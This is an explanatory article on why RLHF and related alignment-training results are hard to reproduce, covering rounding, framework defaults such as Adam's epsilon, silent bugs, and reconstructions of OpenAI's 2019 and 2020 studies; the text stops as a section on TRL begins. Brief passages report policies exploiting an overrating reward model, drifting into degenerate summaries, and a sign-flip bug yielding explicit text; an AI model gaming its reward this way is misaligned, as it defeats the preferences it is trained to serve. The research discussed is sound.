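# How changes in software undermine the reproducibility of alignment training results

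## How alignment training depends on its software

In alignment training, developers adjust a pretrained language model so that its answers follow instructions and fit what people want. The methods have short mathematical descriptions, but running them requires many layers of software that change every few weeks. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) corrected one bug in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many graphics processors (GPUs), without changing the model, data or settings. The trained model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 53.4.

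### The training pipeline

The classic method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes them for a small task, summarizing Reddit posts, on which OpenAI published an influential result in 2020.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model posts and train it to predict human-written summaries of them, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

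Next comes the reward model. People look at two summaries of the same post and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a copy of the SFT model, add an output layer that produces a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x, and train it on the marked pairs with this loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen answer. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 2 in favor of the chosen answer gives a loss of 0.13. Because the loss depends only on the gap, a score of zero has no special meaning.

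In the last stage the model, now the "policy", writes answers of its own. These are the rollouts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. A policy that chased the score alone could wander into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the SFT model:

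reward = r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In code, the divergence becomes a subtraction at every token. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert takes the log-probability that the policy gives the token and subtracts the log-probability that the frozen reference model gives it.

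The algorithm in the classic recipe is PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO can make several updates from one batch of rollouts, and after the first of them the model that is learning is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. A ratio for each token keeps track of the difference, and the loss clips it:

ρ = new probability of the token / old probability of the token

loss = −min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

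Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than another network, the value model, predicted. Lambert gives 0.1 to 0.2 as the usual range for ε. With ε = 0.2, an old probability of 0.10, and a positive advantage, the loss falls as the token's new probability rises to 0.12 and stays flat beyond that, so this batch does not push the probability any higher.

These formulas rely on software computing the same value for each term every time. Before the first update, the old and new models are identical, so ρ should be exactly 1. Dropout, a common training technique that disables random parts of the network, makes two computations of the same token's probability differ, so ρ starts away from 1 and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off for this reason.

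GRPO (group relative policy optimization) keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. Dropping the value model saves considerable memory, since by Lambert's count PPO keeps four models loaded, at about 14 gigabytes each when the policy has 7 billion parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

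### The software stack

The table is ordered from the hardware upward. A kernel (second row) is a small GPU program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication.

| Layer | Examples | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, driver and CUDA (NVIDIA's programming platform) | A100, H100; CUDA 12.8 | Which number formats the hardware offers, and which versions of everything above will run |
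| Kernels | cuBLAS, FlashAttention, FlashInfer | The order of additions inside an operation, and the precision of the running total |
| Deep learning framework | PyTorch | Which kernel handles each operation, the default precision, the random number generator |
| Distributed trainer | FSDP, DeepSpeed, Megatron | How weights and gradients divide among GPUs, and when the pieces come back together |
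| Rollout engine | vLLM, SGLang | How the policy samples its answers, in what precision, and how many at once |
| Preference-tuning library | TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SkyRL | The code of the loss, padding and masking, default settings, how old a rollout may be |
| Evaluator | lm-evaluation-harness, Harbor | The wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the rule for extracting an answer |

Sampling is slow, so reinforcement learning libraries run a rollout engine, which is fast inference software, alongside the trainer. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries, estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 3.7 hours on a single H100 to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each, enough for one training step. In TRL, Hugging Face's own library, a GRPO step draws prompts, generates answers with vLLM, scores them,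 computes the advantages, the loss and its gradients, updates the weights, and copies the new weights to vLLM for the next step.

So two programs with the same weights may compute with them differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes this partly to kernel libraries such as FlashInfer, which inference engines tend to use but training engines cannot. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. During sampling, the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs the first three layers in a 16-bit format and the others in FP8, an 8-bit format, while weight updates stay in 16 bits throughout. This reduces the compute needed for sampling, but the model is then trained on answers generated by a less precise version of itself.

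*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, June 2026), the paper of the OpenThoughts-Agent project, lists the setup of one reinforcement learning run. The run used 24 A100 GPUs, CUDA 12.8, the second version of FSDP, 16 vLLM engines and a modified copy of SkyRL, and it accepted rollouts from a policy up to 16 updates old. The team also names the exact commit (the identifier of a saved state of the code) for three of its repositories. This is more than most papers offer, but the list gives no version number for PyTorch or vLLM, so a reader has to rely on the three repositories to specify them.

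### Why identical mathematics gives different numbers

Computers store only a limited number of digits, so they round after nearly every operation, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. The effect is large in the 16-bit formats that training uses. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that BF16 has 7 bits for the digits of a number (the mantissa), while FP16 has 10. BF16 uses the other three bits to cover a wider range, up to about 3 × 10^38, compared with about 65,500 for FP16.

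With 7 bits, BF16 can hold only every second whole number between 256 and 512. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last bit is zero, which is 256. Hence:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

FP16 represents 257 exactly, so both orders give 258 in that format. In practice, kernels often reduce the problem by keeping the running total in the 32-bit format FP32 and rounding once at the end. But FP32 also rounds, though at a later digit. Yuan and colleagues show that the FP32 sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differs slightly depending on which pair is added first.

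The kernel determines the order of addition, which often depends on how much work the kernel has. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the mechanism. When a batch contains plenty of rows, the kernel assigns each row to one GPU core, which adds up the whole row. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and adds their partial sums at the end. The total for a row can therefore change with the number of other rows in the batch. Suppose a row contains 256, 0, 1 and 1, and the totals are kept in BF16. A single core adding from left to right gets 256. Two cores compute 256 + 0 and 1 + 1, and their partial sums add up to 258.

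The number of GPUs has the same effect. When two GPUs share a large matrix multiplication, each can add half of the numbers in each sum, and the two partial sums are then combined. With four GPUs there are four partial sums, so the numbers are grouped differently.

Thinking Machines finds that sampling results vary on a busy server mostly because the batch size changes, not because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is often claimed. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one GPU, gave bit-for-bit the same answer every time. Training is less deterministic, partly because of attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists four implementations of attention, and in three of them the backward pass, which computes the gradients, is nondeterministic by default. Two of those three have a deterministic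 mode, but deterministic operations are often slower.

An error in the last digit can change much of a model's answer, because each token affects all that follow. Yuan and colleagues report a case in which one configuration gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word on. The team ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations; in FP32 it was zero. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a test of 500 questions, the BF16 standard deviation was 1 point. In reinforcement learning, such errors also affect training,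 because the sampled text is part of the training data and one changed token alters the data for the next update.

### Five routes to a changed result

Rounding differences are one reason a repeated experiment can give a different result, and they can arise without anyone making a mistake, such as when an upgrade brings a faster kernel. PyTorch's developers do not guarantee reproducible results across releases, individual commits or platforms.

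A software update can abruptly change a default that a training script relies on. TF32, for example, is a fast mode on NVIDIA GPUs that reads only the first 10 bits of an FP32 number's mantissa. In older editions of PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy*, the mode is on by default for matrix multiplications; PyTorch now leaves it off for them but on for convolutions. A script that does not set TF32 therefore multiplies matrices at a different precision after the change. According to the same documentation, most neural networks converge equally well either way, so this example is not evidence that the change affected any alignment result. Defaults higher in the software stack, such as the learning rate or the strength of the KL penalty, affect training directly.

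When a bug is silent, training still finishes and produces a plausible model. Lambert's examples include a loss that counts prompt tokens, a reward assigned to the wrong token, and code that treats old probabilities as current ones, which keeps the ratio near 1 so that clipping never starts. The DeepSpeed bug was also silent and entered the library in September 2024, so a researcher who upgraded that autumn could get a worse model from an unchanged script.

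Some old experiments cannot be rerun because their software can no longer be installed. An experiment may need a framework version that depends on an old CUDA version, which does not support any GPU the researcher can get. Someone must then port the code before the experiment can produce a result, and porting can introduce any of the other software changes that affect results.

Unreported implementation details are choices in the code that a paper doesn't mention. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 for the summarization task. One is how the code pads short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have equal length. Many programs use the end-of-text token as filler. Because training code ignores filler, it then also ignores the real end of each summary, and the model often fails to learn when to stop. Another is how the code shortens posts over the 512-token limit. It removes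 the last paragraph, whereas a simpler program would cut at the limit, perhaps mid-sentence.

Even teaching material can contain details of this kind that are easy to miss. Lambert's formula for GRPO divides by the size of the group when it computes the standard deviation. The code in the same lecture calls PyTorch's standard-deviation function, which by default divides by the size minus one. For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the formula gives advantages of ±1 and the code gives about ±0.87. Someone who rebuilt the algorithm from the formula would therefore end up with a different one, though the difference probably matters little. The code scales the advantages by the same factor for every group of four, so the main effect is to give the KL penalty slightly more weight.

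Dependency drift is change over time in the libraries, drivers, kernels or hosted models that an experiment relies on, while the experiment's own code stays the same. Drift can change rounding or default settings, introduce bugs, or make installation fail. A bug that was present from the start is not drift, and neither is a detail that the code contains but the paper omits. Drift and omitted details need different remedies. Freezing a copy of the whole software environment stops drift but does not help a reader who has only the paper. Publishing the code reveals the omitted details, but the code can still stop working within a few years.

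### Repeating an experiment

Fields use the terms rerun, reproduction and replication differently. Here, a rerun executes the same code in the same environment, a reproduction rebuilds the same experiment in new code or a new environment, and a replication tests the same claim with a changed setup. For the OpenThoughts-Agent run, a rerun would start from the listed commits on the same kind of machine. A reproduction would implement the recipe in another library, such as verl instead of SkyRL. A replication might test whether the training data that worked best for this model also works best for a different one. If a rerun fails, that suggests the cause is the environment or chance. If a reproduction fails, the cause may be any of the five routes. A failed replication may mean only that the claim was too broad.

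Training uses random numbers to order the data, initialize new layers and sample rollouts. A number called the seed determines these random numbers. Seed noise is the spread of results between runs that differ only in their seed. Without an estimate of seed noise, nobody can tell whether a 2-point drop after a software upgrade came from the upgrade or from chance.

Raoof and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs of reinforcement learning on agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. They compared three runs that began from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same recipe, data and hardware. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the benchmarks that had guided development and from 26.5% to 28.5% on other benchmarks. The team also evaluated one of the trained models twice, to separate noise in testing from noise in training. The two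 evaluations differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on one with only 50 tasks, so much of the variation on any single benchmark comes from testing.

These runs were near-replicates that differed in seed and in small training choices, namely the step at which the team exported the model and, in one run, the learning rate. Some of the spread may therefore come from those choices, and three runs are too few to estimate the spread with much confidence. Although the paper reports its setup with unusual care, it is hard to tell which learning rate the main run used. The comparison describes 5 × 10^−6 as the departure from the default, but the paper's table of reinforcement learning settings gives 5 × 10^−6 as the rate.

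An upgrade that alters only the rounding will often act like a new seed, changing individual runs without making them better or worse on average. A bug or a changed default can shift the results for every seed in the same direction. Telling these apart takes several runs with and without the change. Limozin and colleagues compared three seeds with the DeepSpeed bug to three without it. The two sets differed by 5.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4 points.

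## Rebuilding OpenAI's first RLHF experiments in newer frameworks

OpenAI published two early studies of language models trained with RLHF, one in 2019 and one in 2020. Shengyi Huang of Hugging Face later rebuilt both, with a different team each time. OpenAI had released training code for the 2019 study, so Huang's team could run the old program alongside a new one and compare the numbers. The 2020 study had no public training code, so his team for that study had to work from the paper, the data and the trained models, and guess the remaining details.

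### What was left of the 2019 experiment

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts. For each style task, 5,000 human choices among four continuations were enough to train a model that labelers preferred to the untrained one, in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The team left out error bars because it had no estimate of the largest source of variance, randomness across training runs.

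The code OpenAI released worked only with a 124-million-parameter model, so even in 2019 an outsider could use it to run only a small version of the experiment behind those percentages.

By 2023 the small version was hard to run too. The instructions in OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* (2019), the study's code repository, specify Python 3.7.3, TensorFlow 1.13.1 and CUDA 10.0, and OpenAI had tested training on machines with eight V100 GPUs. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2023) reports only one kind of machine that still worked. The newer A100 could not be used because it needs a later version of CUDA than TensorFlow 1.x supports. A single V100 ran out of memory because the program spreads a large batch over eight GPUs and has no gradient accumulation, which would let one GPU process the batch in small pieces and add up the gradients. Eight V100s with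 16 gigabytes each also ran out of memory. Eight with 32 gigabytes each were enough, but only Amazon rented out such a machine, at $31.21 an hour. One summarization run took almost four days, or a little under $3,000 at that rate.

Part of the data had disappeared. In the Hugging Face request *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, the user shuyuthriving listed the book passages and a set of Reddit posts among the missing files. In a notice added to its repository, OpenAI said that it had moved its files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's and that the code "may no longer work", but did not mention lost data. Several commands further down the same page still use the Google address. Neither OpenAI nor Huang's team explains how the files were lost.

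The team substituted similar public datasets and noted that this may have changed performance. A frozen copy of the 2019 software would have preserved the libraries, but not the files stored on a server outside the repository or the availability of the right GPUs.

### Two versions of Adam

Huang, Liu and von Werra rewrote the program in PyTorch and in JAX, another deep learning framework. The most important difference they found was in Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. With the same settings, PyTorch's Adam changed the policy much more at the start of training than TensorFlow's did.

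Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. It moves the weight by roughly m/√v times the learning rate α. Both averages start at zero and are too small in the first steps, so Adam divides them by correction factors that approach 1 as the step number t grows:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget old gradients. A small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, and the two frameworks add it at different points. PyTorch adds it after the correction:

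PyTorch step = α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

TensorFlow adds it to the uncorrected average and applies the correction for v to the learning rate instead:

TensorFlow step = α · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) · m̂ / (√v + ε)

To compare them, multiply the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by √(1 − β₂ᵗ). Since √v̂ times that factor is √v, the result is:

PyTorch step = α · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) · m̂ / (√v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

The only remaining difference is in the last term. TensorFlow's ε is constant, while PyTorch's effective ε starts small and grows. With β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10^−5, the values are:

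| Step | PyTorch's effective ε | TensorFlow's ε | TensorFlow's divided by PyTorch's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^−7 | 10^−5 | 32 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 10^−5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 × 10^−6 | 10^−5 | 1.3 |

A smaller ε means a larger step, especially for weights with tiny gradients. At step 1, m̂ equals the gradient g, and √v is about 0.032 times the size of g. If g is 0.01, PyTorch moves the weight by 0.999α and TensorFlow moves it by 0.97α, a difference of about 3%. If g is 10^−5, PyTorch moves it by 0.5α and TensorFlow by 0.03α, a factor of 16.

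Neither version is a bug. Kingma and Ba gave both in the paper that introduced Adam, using a different symbol for the constant in TensorFlow's form. But users of either library set the constant through an argument for epsilon, and copying 10^−5 from one program to the other changes the algorithm.

To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra saved the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's original program and fed the same data to the new one. They compared the policies after two epochs (passes over a batch of rollouts). The third column of numbers comes from a version of Adam they wrote in PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula.

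| After two epochs | Original (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of probability ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far, measured by KL divergence, and PPO clipped 4.4 times as many ratios. Changing the optimizer's formula removed nearly all of the gap. Since the data were identical, this is strong evidence that the formula caused the gap.

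The evidence that this difference in Adam affects the finished model is weaker. At the paper's settings of 2 million answers, 1,024 to a batch and four updates per batch, training takes about 7,800 updates, so PyTorch's effective ε reaches 80% of TensorFlow's about an eighth of the way through. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the two optimizers ended with roughly similar performance. With GPT-2 XL, about twelve times as large, PyTorch's Adam produced much larger spikes in both the KL divergence and the score. On the cheerfulness task, the divergence reached 17.5 in one seed, against a target of 6 in the reconstruction and 10 in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. The team suspected that large early updates could compound, because a larger shift in probabilities raises the KL penalty in the next round of rewards, but did not test this separately.

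Dependency drift had an indirect effect in this case. Hardware and libraries had changed, so researchers had to port the program to use current machines, and the port replaced TensorFlow's version of Adam with PyTorch's. Both versions are valid, and neither framework had changed its formula.

### Smaller differences between the frameworks

The reconstruction revealed another default that differs between TensorFlow and PyTorch, in a step called whitening. Before each update, the program subtracts the mean from the rewards, divides by their standard deviation and adds the mean back, to keep their spread steady. TensorFlow's variance function divides by the number of values, n, while PyTorch's divides by n − 1 by default. The same PyTorch default changes GRPO's advantages in small groups.

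Huang, Liu and von Werra show the effect on the nine numbers from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. The mean is 1.6 in both frameworks, but the variance is 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.075 in PyTorch. As a result, whitening turns 1.2 into 0.05 in TensorFlow and 0.14 in PyTorch, and it turns 2.0 into 3.15 in TensorFlow and 3.06 in PyTorch.

The difference was smaller in this experiment than in the example. The two standard deviations differ by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which makes a 6% difference for nine numbers. A batch of 1,024 answers with 24 tokens each has 24,576 rewards, so the difference is only 0.002%. Even if each of the eight GPUs whitens only its own share, the difference stays below 0.02%. This could hardly have changed the trained model, but matching the default still matters for someone who wants to compare a port's numbers with the original's, because it removes one cause of disagreement.

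Other differences could have done more harm. OpenAI's 2019 program always samples a fixed number of tokens and ignores any end-of-text token, while Hugging Face's transformers library stops at that token. To turn this off, a user has to change the settings stored with the model. Passing an empty value in the generation settings doesn't work, because the model's own settings override it.

A port can also go wrong in how it handles temperature. Sampling below a temperature of 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and OpenAI's program applies the same temperature when it later computes the probabilities of the sampled tokens. A port that leaves this out trains a different distribution from the one it samples. When Huang's team informally tested this omission, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

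The old program also seems to contain a bug. Each of the eight GPU processes gets its own seed for sampling, but all eight shuffle the dataset with the same seed. Anyone who rebuilds an experiment has to decide whether to copy such errors, because fixing them improves the program but makes its results harder to compare with the original ones.

### What the matching curves prove

For the final comparison, Huang's team trained the 124-million-parameter model on both style tasks with ten seeds each. The reconstruction's repository, `vwxyzjn/lm-human-preference-details`, includes plotting commands for 17 logged quantities, among them the score, the KL divergence, the clipping rate and the value model's error. The curves from the old and new programs nearly coincide. The new runs are tagged as using TensorFlow-style Adam.

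A wrong program is unlikely to match this many curves throughout training by luck, so the comparison is strong evidence that the new code carries out the same algorithm as the old. A run that finishes smoothly and produces fluent text is much weaker evidence, as an accident in the original project shows. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because labelers rated such text lowest. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had ended.

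The match does not verify the published figures of 88% and 86%, though, because both programs ran on substitute text and a model about a sixth the size of the paper's, and no people rated the outputs.

Huang, Liu and von Werra did not try to reproduce the summarization tasks in full, because training was slow and brittle. In the one run they describe, the reward rose, but the model did not behave like the "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues had reported, which copied whole sentences from the post while skipping greetings and other preamble. The smaller model, the replacement data or chance could each explain this difference, and one run is not enough to tell which.

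The reconstruction may itself become harder to reproduce over time. Its installation instructions fix PyTorch at version 2.0.1 and JAX at 0.4.8, but they install Hugging Face's file-download library from its main branch, so the version depends on the installation date.

### The summarization study, rebuilt without training code

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied RLHF to larger models and a single main task, summarizing Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 human comparisons and trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only on examples. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better, and labelers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after a correction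 for their greater length.

OpenAI trained the example-only models with 16-bit weights and nearly everything else with 32-bit weights, which had worked better for reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges that the team forgot to correct for this difference in the human evaluation. The team estimated that the mistake hurt the example-only models less than a 20% increase in size would have helped them. This effect is small compared with a tenfold difference in size, so it does not threaten the main result.

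Most outsiders could never realistically have repeated OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) exactly. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. The paper's repository has the comparisons and the code to run the trained models, but no instructions for training them, so outsiders had no original training curves to compare with those from a new program.

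In their 2024 reproduction, Huang and colleagues used the openly available Pythia models at sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used one learning rate, 3 × 10^−6, for all three stages and all three sizes, and ran every configuration with four seeds. OpenAI had tried at least seven learning rates for its SFT models and its reward models. It had also trained each reward model with three to ten seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. OpenAI's results therefore describe policies trained against the best of several reward models, while the reproduction reports results without this selection, including the runs that failed.

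### Details that make or break the pipeline

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details, several of which concern the token that marks the end of a text. They recommend a separate padding token because an SFT model trained with the end token as padding often fails to learn when to stop.

The damage would carry over into reinforcement learning. In the rebuilt pipeline, the policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program then cuts the answer at the first end token. (OpenAI's limit was 48, but the same summaries take up to 53 tokens with Pythia's tokenizer.) An answer with no end token gets a score of −1, whatever its content. A policy that had never learned to produce the end token would get −1 for almost every answer, so the scores would give PPO little information about which summaries were better.

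The −1 rule is an inference. OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within the limit, and the 2019 program had a similar penalty for continuations that lacked a period in the right place, so Huang's team suspected the 2020 program worked the same way.

The fixed score is necessary because the reward model produces a number at every token, but only the number at the end token is meaningful, since training uses no other. In one example from the reproduction, a summary ends with "leave me alone?" followed by the end token. The model produces −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark, and the real score, 0.65, at the end token.

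To find the right position, the program looks for the first padding token and steps back by one. If the padding and end tokens were the same, it would find the end token, step back to the question mark and return 0.24 without crashing. The 2019 program didn't have this problem because it took the reward at the last token of a fixed-length answer. The two OpenAI programs, a year apart, therefore read the reward at different positions.

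The side of the padding also matters. The transformers library needs padding on the left when a model generates text, but the team trained its reward model with padding on the right. The program therefore has to specify which tokens the model should ignore and where the real text begins. When it does this correctly, only rounding differences remain. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score differed by about 0.0005 between left and right padding.

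The reproduction turns off dropout at every stage. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 when it generated an answer. With dropout on, a second computation might return 0.13, making the probability ratio 1.3 before any update to the policy. If the advantage is positive and PPO clips at 1.2, this token contributes nothing to the update. Dropout also distorts the KL penalty. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.26, so the program would penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model with identical weights. Ziegler and colleagues had already reported in their 2019 paper that they trained without dropout, so a careful reader would have gotten this setting right.

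When a post exceeds the 512-token limit, OpenAI's rule is to drop the last paragraph. In the reproduction's example, this shortens a post from 519 tokens to 449, whereas a simple cut at the limit would have removed only 7 tokens. The rule can therefore remove information that a good summary needs. Huang's team presents the rule as a finding from the code, but Stiennon and colleagues state in an appendix that they truncate posts at line breaks, so the detail was reported but is easy to miss.

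Huang and colleagues also seem to have missed that OpenAI used a larger set of posts for reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained its policies on a million answers, and the SFT dataset has 116,722 training posts, so they made what they call an educated guess that OpenAI had gone through those posts about 8.6 times. Yet the appendix to the 2020 paper states that OpenAI used a set of 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which does not need human-written summaries. With 5% held out for validation, a million answers would mean fewer than four passes. The two teams thus probably trained on different prompts. Nobody has shown that this affected the results, and it may well not have, since the larger set comes from the same source with looser filters.

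The paper's formula for initializing the reward model can be read in two ways. Stiennon and colleagues write that the weights of the new output layer are drawn from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network. Huang and colleagues call this a typo, because the code uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). But the second parameter of N is usually the variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), so the paper and the code may well agree. A programmer who took 1/(d + 1) as the standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose width is 2,048.

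### Results and failed runs

Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between each model's summary and the human-written one. They also measured how often their reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 and with people's choices in the validation data.

| Pythia model | Reward model's agreement with people | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Final policy, judged by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% | Two of the four runs won less than 20% of comparisons |
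| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% | Better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion model |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% | Best run won nearly 80% of comparisons |

The reward models' agreement with people rose steadily with model size, and the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.4 points, so seed noise does not explain the trend. The size of the gain is also close to the original result. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 1.8 points each time they doubled the model. At that rate, going from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, which is 2.8 doublings, would add about 5 points, and the reproduction found 6.1. The comparison is rough, since the teams may have scored different selections of the validation data.

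In the two failed runs, the policies drifted far from the SFT model, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and wrote summaries with the spaces between words missing. These runs still ended with higher total reward, which is what PPO optimizes, than the other runs. At 0.05 per unit of KL, the penalty subtracted 4.25 points of reward at a divergence of 85, but the reward model overrated the summaries by more than the penalty subtracted.

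The 1-billion-parameter reward models may partly explain the drift, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. They can't fully explain it, because the other two seeds at that size did not drift in the same way. OpenAI had seen the same kind of failure in 2020. As it weakened the KL penalty, labelers at first liked the summaries more and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Judging by these four seeds, a team that did only one run at 1 billion parameters would have had an even chance of concluding that the method does not work.

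The team also tested reward whitening, an option it had kept from the 2019 program. Models trained with whitening won fewer comparisons, but they also wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Whitening therefore seems to have changed the length of the summaries more than their quality, which would not have been clear from the win rate alone. PPO policies, by contrast, beat SFT models at every length.

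The team also trained DPO models on the same preference pairs in the same order. The score that the DPO formula implies for each answer agreed with people less often than the separate reward model's score did, at all three model sizes and for all four seeds. The team suspected, among other causes, that DPO spreads its loss over every token while the reward model learns only from the end token, but it did not test that explanation.

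Strictly speaking, the 2024 project is closer to a replication than a reproduction, although its paper uses the latter term. It tested OpenAI's claim with a different model family, learning rate and judge, and probably with different prompts. The gains from RLHF still grew with model size, which makes the claim more credible because it evidently does not depend on OpenAI's private models or on carefully tuned settings.

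The figures of 61% and 43% are not directly comparable with the GPT-3.5 results because they came from human labelers. GPT-3.5 may favor different summaries, perhaps longer ones, as Huang and colleagues suggest. The only direct comparison with the original work uses OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, which they evaluated with GPT-3.5 alongside their own. Extending that comparison later would require GPT-3.5, a hosted model that OpenAI can retire.

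### What later pipelines kept

Newer open software has adopted the rebuilt pipelines. When Hugging Face rewrote the PPO code in its TRL library in 2024, the *PPOv2 Trainer* documentation listed both reconstructions as references alongside OpenAI's two papers. The example command in the current documentation, *PPO Trainer*, still uses the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and the learning rate of 3 × 10^−6, and it sets a penalty of 1.0 for answers without an end token, so a guess about OpenAI's unpublished program is now an ordinary setting in a public library.

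Researchers can adopt a pipeline without repeating the comparison with OpenAI's results. The 2024 code is public, and vwxyzjn's *summarize_from_feedback_details* gives commands for running all three stages with four seeds on a cluster of machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* now offers settings for replicating several published papers. The example for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 builds on Open-R1, an open project to recreate that model. It covers training for reasoning and has no bearing on the early work with human preferences. Settings also show only how one might attempt a replication, and someone still has to run it and report the outcome.

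Researchers still use the summarization task. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with PPO beat its SFT model in 70.4% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge, and in 65.8% when a small open reward model judged the same outputs. Both figures are win rates against an SFT model, whereas OpenAI and Huang's team measured wins over human-written summaries, so the 2025 figures can't be used to confirm or correct either earlier result.

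## One preference-tuning script across versions of the TRL library

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models after pretraining. The user supplies a model, a dataset and a few settings, and the library provides the loss, the data preparation and defaults for the remaining settings. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the first stable release on March 31, 2026, reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Unsloth and Axolotl, two other popular training tools, build on TRL's code, so the results in a paper that names only one of them still depend on a TRL version.

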